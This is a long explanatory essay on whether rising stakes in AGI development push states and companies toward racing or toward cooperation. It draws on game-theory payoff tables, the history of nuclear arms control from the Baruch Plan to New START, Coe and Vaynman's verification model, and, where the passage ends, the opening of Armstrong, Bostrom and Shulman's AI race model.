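# Whether higher stakes in AI intensify races or motivate cooperation between states and developers

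## What is at stake in an AI race, and what the two views predict

Technology companies in several countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all economically and militarily important mental work. Many people who expect them to succeed think that whoever builds AGI first will gain an enormous advantage, and many of them also think that it could escape human control and harm everyone. They disagree about how governments and companies will behave as AGI gets closer. Some expect rivals to hurry and drop any safety rules that slow them down. Others expect the shared danger to push rivals to agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did for some of their nuclear weapons.

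Which view is right matters to anyone working on safety rules now. If belief in powerful AI weakens safety governance, the rules need to be in place before that belief spreads, and people who warn loudly about the technology may be helping to speed up its development. If the belief strengthens governance, the warnings help, and treaties that look hopeless today may become possible later.

Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that such AI could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for superintelligence to give a state such a lead. The gain in military power has to be sudden, because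 rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and it has to defeat the nuclear weapons that now deter an attack.

Not everyone thinks this is likely. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, and other writers who argue that spies would soon erase the leader's advantage. But a belief can drive a race even if it is mistaken. Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that "decision makers act in terms of the vulnerability they feel".

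Two parties working on the same technology are in a race only if each goes faster, or takes less care, than it would without the other. By that definition, it is not obvious that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that even the United States has raced consistently, because it has often loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

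### The prize, the cost of losing and the shared loss

"Stakes" means what an actor expects to gain or lose from advanced AI, and the word covers three rather different things.

The prize in an AI race is the advantage of developing decisive AI first. For a state, that might be military superiority over everyone else, and for a company it might be leadership of a huge market. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates of AI's economic value as high as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide.

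The harm from losing the race is how much worse off an actor is if a rival develops advanced AI first, even if the rival's AI works exactly as intended. A state might no longer be able to resist the rival's demands, and a company might lose its customers and then its investors.

The shared loss is a catastrophe that harms every competitor, whoever caused it. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would suffer too, and vice versa. For a company, the equivalent is a competitor's accident that destroys the whole industry. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 assume this kind of shared loss. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what every laboratory stood to gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

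In an AI race, the prize for winning can be large while the cost of losing is small, or the reverse. A government with no wish to dominate others may care little for the prize and still dread losing. Katzke and Futerman assume states of this kind, which want above all to survive. Coming second might also be tolerable. Abraham and colleagues give the runner-up in their model a positive payoff, since it too will adopt the technology once the winner has built it.

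A forecast of more powerful AI usually raises all three parts of the stakes, which affect cooperation differently. Jervis, writing about states and weapons, separated what a state gains by exploiting a rival that holds back, what it suffers when a rival exploits it, and what both suffer if cooperation breaks down. These correspond fairly well to the prize, the harm from losing and the shared loss. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when the first two are smaller and the third is larger. Higher stakes can therefore intensify a rivalry or ease it, depending on which part decision-makers believe has grown most.

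Jervis thought the fear of being exploited did the most damage to cooperation. In an example he borrowed from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to run off after a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

### The two views

The escalation view holds that higher stakes make rivals race harder and weaken safety rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand that economic and military predominance was at stake, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He argued that any treaty would be unstable because each side would be tempted to break out and reach superintelligence first. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race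 and International Security* (2025) also predicts that the contest between the United States and China will intensify as AGI gets closer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay of August 2026, quotes Aschenbrenner's passage in order to dispute it.

The restraint view holds that higher stakes push rivals to limit themselves jointly. Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion. An AI able to overpower a superpower's armies would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A rival that saw it coming would also have a reason to attack before it was finished. A state that cares about its own survival should therefore prefer that nobody build it.

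The two sides disagree partly because they focus on different stakes. Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests on the benefits of winning and the harm of losing, while Katzke and Futerman focus mostly on war and loss of control, which would hurt the winner too. They acknowledge that a shared loss does not produce restraint by itself. Suppose Washington believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if America does not. Suppose it also regards the two outcomes as equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will then build, although the project endangers humanity. It could change its mind if it had a way of holding back that also held China back.

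### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Two states can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure and provoke a response. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Jervis observes that such a navy was bound to threaten any country whose coast it could raid or whose trade it could cut off.

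Game theorists model situations like this with tables of payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a simple arms race in which building a weapon costs 1, and if only one state has the weapon, it can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each spends 1 and gains nothing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

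The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and 1 by building. If B builds, A gets −2 by refraining and −1 by building. A does better by building in either case, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both build and get −1 each, when they would have got 0 each if both had refrained.

Now suppose that the weapon also causes a disaster that harms both sides, whoever builds it. Each side's payoff then falls by 3 in every cell except the one where both refrain.

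| Coordination game | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| A builds | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B refrains, A now does better to refrain too. If B builds, A still does better to build, since −4 is better than −5. Each side does best by matching the other, which makes this a coordination game. Jervis calls it a stag hunt, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Once both sides refrain, neither has a reason to start building. But mutual racing is just as stable, so rivals who are already racing may continue.

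A larger advantage from being first can bring back the prisoner's dilemma. If a state that alone has the weapon gains 6 instead of 2, while its rival's loss stays the same, then building against a restrained rival is worth 2, and the dilemma returns. Abraham and colleagues derive a general threshold of this kind, which compares the advantage of being first with the shared loss.

Raising the loss has a different effect from raising the gain. If the gain is 2 again but the state without the weapon loses 10, the game is still a coordination game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same result in its own model of AI, where fear of losing never turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. But refraining becomes much riskier. When the loss was 2, it made sense for A to refrain if it thought B's chance of refraining was above one in three. With a loss of 10, A has to think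 that chance is above 82 percent. This is why verification, meaning checks that the other side is keeping an agreement, matters so much in these arguments.

A very large shared loss can also turn the race into a game of chicken. Jervis notes that this happens when mutual racing becomes even worse for each side than being exploited. A side that expects its rival to keep racing then does better to give way, so each has an incentive to persuade the other that it will never stop. If a government constantly talks about the end of the world, a reckless rival may expect it to back down.

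These tables are simplified. The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Conclusions also depend heavily on which outcomes the analyst lists. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The officer who wrote it recommended building after comparing Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but he left out the case in which neither built.

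### What each view predicts

The escalation view predicts that development will speed up as expectations rise and that safety work will get a shrinking share of the effort. The restraint view predicts that at some point governments or developers will go more slowly than they could. Rising budgets alone do little to show which view is right, because a technology that is becoming more useful will attract money under either.

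Safety promises probably give a sharper test. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until it passes certain tests, and a competitor then releases a better one. The escalation view predicts that the company will shorten the tests or rewrite the promise. If it keeps the promise and loses customers as a result, that is evidence for the restraint view.

The views also differ on how far cooperation will go. Rivals in a hard race may still sign joint declarations, because doing so doesn't require them to give anything up. Under the escalation view, they are unlikely to accept limits that would make them give up speed, money or secrecy. Under the restraint view, such limits are likely to follow once enough of the people in charge take the shared loss seriously.

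The restraint view is harder to refute because a coordination game can settle into racing as well as restraint, so observing a race does not show that the view is wrong. A better test is how rivals behave once they can check on each other. In a coordination game, good evidence that the other side has slowed down is a reason to slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma played once, it is an opportunity to get ahead. Rivals who face each other repeatedly can sometimes enforce restraint by threatening to retaliate later, but Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive only once and end the game.

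### Four steps of cooperation

Cooperation between rivals comes in degrees. From the weakest to the strongest, the steps are:

1. A statement, in which rivals declare a shared concern or intention. Katzke and Futerman count a public promise as a relatively weak commitment, since a state that breaks it risks little beyond its credibility.
2. An exchange of information. During the Cold War, Rendall and colleagues recall, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
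3. A voluntary rule, which participants agree to follow although nobody can compel them. Six AI and chip companies accepted one in September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US government's term for AI in general). It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.
4. A verified limit, which caps something that matters to the race and lets each side check that the other is complying.

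Auditors may confirm that a company has the safety controls it promised, but those controls are still voluntary, and the company can develop its next model as fast as it likes.

Verified limits between states are rare. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure of compliance without learning secrets that threaten the inspected state's security. The checks need not be perfect to be useful. Jervis argued that inspection helps by giving warning of danger, and that rivals can split a large bargain into a series of small ones so that a single act of cheating does the victim little harm.

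### Why timing does not show cause

These predictions are hard to test against recent history because much else changed as expectations about AI rose. Models became far more capable, investment grew enormously, and governments changed, including the one in Washington in January 2025. If a company cuts its safety testing a year after its leaders begin to talk about superintelligence, the talk may reflect a belief that led to the cut, but the cause may also be pressure from investors or a new administration that wants fewer rules.

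Causation may even run the other way, because a company that already wants to move fast, and wants the government to let it, has an interest in saying that the stakes are high. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the narrative of a Chinese drive for superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

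The order of events alone is weak evidence. It is stronger when the people involved named a rival or a danger as their reason at the time, especially if saying so hurt their interests. Experiments can also help, because a researcher can change one part of the stakes while holding the others constant.

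## 1945 to 1991: how the nuclear powers raced and then agreed limits

The nuclear arms race is the best-documented case of rivals competing for a weapon they thought decisive and later agreeing to limit it. It began in August 1945, when the United States used two atomic bombs against Japan and Joseph Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet one. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads produced by 2013. Yet from 1963 the two states signed a series of agreements, and many of the people involved explained their reasons in memos, letters and memoirs.

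### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to limit nuclear weapons came while only the United States had them. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant, the committee did not think inspection and policing would be enough. It also wanted the authority to do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory summarises the argument, a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a new threat.

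President Truman gave the negotiations to the financier Bernard Baruch, who hardened the proposal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, his main changes were to add fixed penalties for violations, such as owning a bomb illegally, and to insist that no state could use its United Nations veto to escape them. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

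Each side had a reason to reject the sequence the other wanted. If the Americans disarmed first and the inspectors never came, the Soviet Union could finish its bomb in secret. If the Soviet Union accepted controls first, it would have to stop developing a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and a UN majority friendly to Washington could vote to punish it. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly.

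The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files which suggest that no compromise was available. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser complained that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But his bomb programme was already under way, and the Wilson Center thinks he mainly wanted to deny Washington a political victory. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either.

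At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*, the plan had no prospect of taking effect.

This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wanted the bomb whatever the other did. But it is weaker evidence against the restraint view than it first appears, because the stakes in 1946 were almost entirely what a country would gain by winning the race or suffer by losing it. The United States had about eleven bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so a war could not yet have destroyed both countries. Scientists predicted that a war would one day do so, but this shared loss was still a forecast, as it is for superintelligence now.

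### The hydrogen bomb and the growth of the arsenals

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as roughly a thousand times more powerful. The scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission all opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting every country to promise not to develop the weapon. They thought the promise could work without inspectors, because a country that broke it would have to test the bomb, and other countries would probably detect the explosion.

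Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting with his advisers. He asked whether the Russians could build it. When the advisers said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice. This is unusually direct evidence for the escalation view, because a leader sped up for fear that a rival would get there first and said so at the time.

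He was probably right about the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or stupidity and pressed on. But Washington never made the offer, so nobody can be sure. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952. The Soviet Union followed with a smaller one in 1953 and a full-scale one in 1955.

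Both arsenals grew quickly, as these estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* show. (CNDP is an Indian disarmament coalition.)

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | 0 |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 |

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, though the American figures are probably a little high. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it held over 40,700, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Hypertextbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads* quotes an estimate of about 70,300 worldwide that year.

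A simple version of the restraint view cannot explain why the two governments took nearly two decades to reach a significant nuclear agreement and 27 years to limit their main weapons. Both knew that every addition to the arsenals made a possible war worse for both sides.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the agreements that followed

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to offset the large American lead in long-range weapons. An American spy plane photographed the sites in October, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft over the island. The same day American ships dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw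 the missiles, in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct teletype line, the "hotline". The agreement demanded little of either side and limited no weapons, but it was useful because both had seen that delay or misunderstanding might start a war.

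In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which made it much harder to develop very large bombs. They still allowed underground tests because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. According to Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the Americans and the Soviets accepted in principle that inspectors might visit suspicious sites, but the Americans wanted more visits than the Soviets would allow, and Moscow regarded compulsory inspection as espionage. They therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

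The crisis probably hastened the test ban, but talks had begun in 1958, and public alarm about radioactive fallout had been building for years. In December 1962, less than two months after the crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the time had come to end nuclear tests, and he made a real concession by offering to accept two or three inspections a year. Other scares seem to have mattered less. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms and technical failures of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control.

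The Cuban missile crisis also gave the Soviet Union a reason to arm. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, warned an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. CNDP estimates that the Soviet nuclear stockpile nearly doubled between 1962 and 1965. Soviet leaders had learned how close they could come to a nuclear war that would devastate both sides, and what it was like to face one from the weaker position, so it isn't surprising that they negotiated with the United States while building more weapons.

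In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which placed most of its restrictions on other countries. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their civilian reactors. The two rivals gave up the right to hand nuclear weapons to allies and, along with the other recognised nuclear powers, promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but with no deadline. The treaty did not limit their own arsenals. Rivals seem to find it easier to keep newcomers out of a race than to slow down themselves.

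### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

The United States first proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964. It asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials did not really want the inspections either. Coe and Vaynman quote a government paper from that year warning that inspections could reveal sensitive information about American warheads. A senior official later said the idea had been no more acceptable to his own side than to the Russians.

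Eight years later the two governments signed a similar agreement, SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to spy satellites. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. For five years the United States could have up to roughly 1,700 launchers for long-range missiles and the Soviet Union up to roughly 2,350. But SALT I did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries soon fitted several warheads to a single missile. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for another fourteen years.

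The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day in May 1972, was more unusual because each country gave up trying to defend its whole territory against nuclear attack. The treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each. The reasoning was that a shield would push the other side to build more missiles to get through it, and that a government that trusted its shield might be tempted to strike first. The treaty did not restrict offensive weapons, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

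States had motives for arms control besides fear of a shared catastrophe. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued them together in negotiating the ABM Treaty. A treaty can therefore impose real limits and still help a state compete.

### The INF Treaty

By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit targets across Europe, and the United States was preparing to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Moscow with very little warning. Satellites could not reliably track launchers that moved at night, so a ban needed inspectors. The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, ended without an agreement.

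American negotiators had asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. As agreement came closer, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and might learn about stealth technology and radar. Colleagues nicknamed the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would, in theory, have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections.

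The banned SS-20 missile was made in the same factory as the SS-25, a permitted missile with an identical first stage. The Americans therefore designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured each missile's second stage without opening its container. The scanner could show whether a banned missile was leaving the plant but disclosed little else about the permitted ones.

By 1986 Soviet leaders had changed their minds about the danger of inspections. At a Politburo meeting that August, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were, but the politicians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman conclude from memoirs and Politburo accounts that the politicians expected inspections to embarrass the army without weakening the country.

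The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroying all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700, about two-thirds of them Soviet, while inspectors watched. The treaty did not restrict similar missiles on ships and aircraft, longer-range missiles, or the nuclear material from the dismantled warheads. In July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, the two governments signed START I, which cut their long-range forces and used many of the same inspection methods.

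### The treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was on paper the most complete of these agreements. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and allowed work with biological agents only for peaceful and protective purposes, but it had no inspectors. The United States gave up little by signing, since President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter attack.

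The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many in the laboratories of Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

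A contagious weapon can infect the country that uses it, so here too both sides stood to lose, but the Soviet government still broke its word. Nobody could check compliance, and some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. Even the discovery of the Soviet cheating did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who found that the United States passed up a chance of routine inspections in Russia, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

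Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argue that the United States usually hesitates to punish violations because officials want to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, detecting violations is not enough to deter them, because a government that expects no punishment has little reason to fear being caught.

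### Arms control since New START expired

Most of the arms control system built after 1963 is gone. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, by 2023 the parties had abandoned the INF Treaty and two agreements on overflights and conventional forces in Europe, and Russia had suspended information exchanges under New START. That treaty, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

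President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated. President Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by an organisation that campaigns for such treaties. The administration wanted a deal that included China. As of December 2026, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China.

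Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they set out no steps towards limits. They also gave no timetable, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

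China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Trump told Fox News that the Chinese ask whether the United States will first cut 2,000 weapons. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to dislike the freeze proposed in 1964, which would have locked in its inferiority. The total number of warheads in the world is still falling, but SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, attributes this entirely to the United States and Russia dismantling retired warheads. It expects new warheads to enter the stockpiles faster than old ones leave.

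### Why enemies have reasons to agree

In 1961, a year before the Cuban crisis, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if war comes, or reduces the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* calls this the most generally accepted definition. Enemies can share all of these interests while disagreeing about everything else. The hotline counts as arms control under this definition, although it removed no weapons. An increase in some kinds of weapon might also count if it made both sides less afraid of a surprise attack.

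In his 1978 account of the security dilemma, Jervis explained that how easily states can act on such interests depends on two variables. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state that waits may lose everything, so each side arms early and treats small changes as threats. If defending is easier, a state can fall somewhat behind and remain safe. The second is whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. If they do, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and a rival that buys weapons for attack reveals that it may intend to use them. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier and the two kinds of weapons look the same.

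Nuclear weapons fit this scheme oddly, because no country can stop a large nuclear attack, yet Jervis argued that they can have the same effect as strong defences. If both sides have missiles that would survive a first strike, the attacker will be destroyed in return. Each side can have enough weapons to retaliate without threatening the other's ability to do the same, and beyond that point extra warheads add little safety. By this logic, missiles hidden in submarines are fairly harmless, but a national missile shield is threatening because it might protect a government that struck first. The ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, makes sense on these terms.

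The theory does less well at explaining which weapons states choose to limit. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence that governments between the world wars tried to restrict offensive weapons and permit defensive ones, and found little. Governments discussed the distinction, but each tended to claim that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. Jervis's argument also makes the long build-up harder to explain. If a few hundred survivable weapons were enough, tens of thousands were a waste, yet both governments paid for them. Coe and Vaynman cite an estimate that the American nuclear programme alone cost at least $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars.

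### Why agreements are rare

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this rarity puzzling because an arms race, like a war, costs both sides money that they could save by agreeing on the likely result in advance. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

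They answer that a visit that proves a base has no banned missiles may also show an enemy how to attack the base. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

They set this out in a model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Leaving out a term for impatience, the first state will keep an agreement if

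[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *d* is the chance that the other side detects it before it succeeds, and *c* is the cost of arming. *R* is the reward for complying, which the state loses if it is caught. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught. The left side is the expected punishment for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

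Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, *c* is 1 and *R* is 10. If successful cheating is worth 40, the other side needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting it. If it is worth 75, the required chance rises to 61 percent. Suppose also that inspections thorough enough to give more than a 50 percent chance of detection would expose the state's defences. An agreement is then possible when cheating is worth 40, but not when it is worth 75.

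In Coe and Vaynman's model, a bigger prize makes agreement harder because it requires closer inspection. They prove that when inspection reveals nothing else of military value, a deal is possible however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the state doing the monitoring would be no worse off than in an open race, and both states would save the cost of racing. The proof assumes that the two governments know each other's payoffs, and it leaves out accidents and domestic politics. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a very large prize alone rules out agreement.

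Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three rivalries.

- **The great powers between the world wars** limited battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which needed no inspectors, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so only close inspection would have worked, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had.
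- **Iraq and the United States** never reached a stable agreement before the 2003 invasion. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The most disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his bodyguards, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.
- **The Cold War superpowers** understood the problem early. A CIA estimate of 1951 observed that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American secrets less safe. The Soviet Union did accept inspections under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, but it had no military secrets in Antarctica.

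These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the arming the inspection problem caused. The evidence for the inspection problem's role comes from documents about a few negotiations. The documents are often explicit, but there were usually other causes too. AI may be an even harder case, since Vaynman and Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical.

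### Danger, parity or verification

The danger of nuclear war alone cannot explain the timing of the limits. It was already severe by the mid-1950s, but the superpowers agreed on little until 1963. The near-disaster of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis fits the timing better and probably helped produce the hotline and the test ban, but both were modest measures. The more demanding limits came in 1972, ten years after the crisis, and in 1987, after another fifteen years of building weapons.

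Rough parity seems to have mattered for limits on the number of weapons. The Soviet Union refused a freeze when it was far behind and accepted one once it had nearly caught up. Parity mattered less for the test ban, which the two sides signed when the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

Of the possible explanations for these agreements, workable verification fits the most cases. In 1963 the negotiators banned only the tests they could detect, in 1972 they limited what satellites could count, and in 1987 they needed a new scanner to verify compliance. The Soviet Union broke the one agreement without any checks on a huge scale. But Coe and Vaynman rely on a comparison between the failed freeze of 1964 and the success of SALT I, and satellites and parity both arrived between the two, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. Vaynman also attributes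 the INF Treaty partly to political upheaval in both countries, which made each government less sure that the other would cheat and so more willing to risk an agreement with strict inspection.

For a race towards a decisive advantage, the order of events may matter more than any of these causes. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to forgo the atomic bomb or the hydrogen bomb before they had them. They accepted limits on their main weapons after both had built enough to destroy each other, when a few hundred more would have gained them nothing and both had more to lose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) counts the strategic arms agreements among the precedents for a pause in AI development, but a pause would have to come while each side still thought it could gain a decisive advantage.

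The ABM Treaty comes closest to being an exception. A missile defense that worked might have given its owner a decisive advantage, and both governments gave it up before anyone had one. At the time, the available interceptors were expensive and worked poorly, and satellites could spot the large radars that a national system would need.

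## 2013 to 2022: the first models of an AI race

The Cold War offers few examples of rivals giving up a decisive weapon before either had it. Researchers who wanted to know how such a race might go for AI had to rely on mathematical models. An early paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), examined how much safety competing teams would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper, which also appeared as a journal article in 2016.

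### How the model works

The race has four steps.

1. Each team has a level of capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Safety slows a team down. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

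The higher μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by skimping on safety. When μ is low, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

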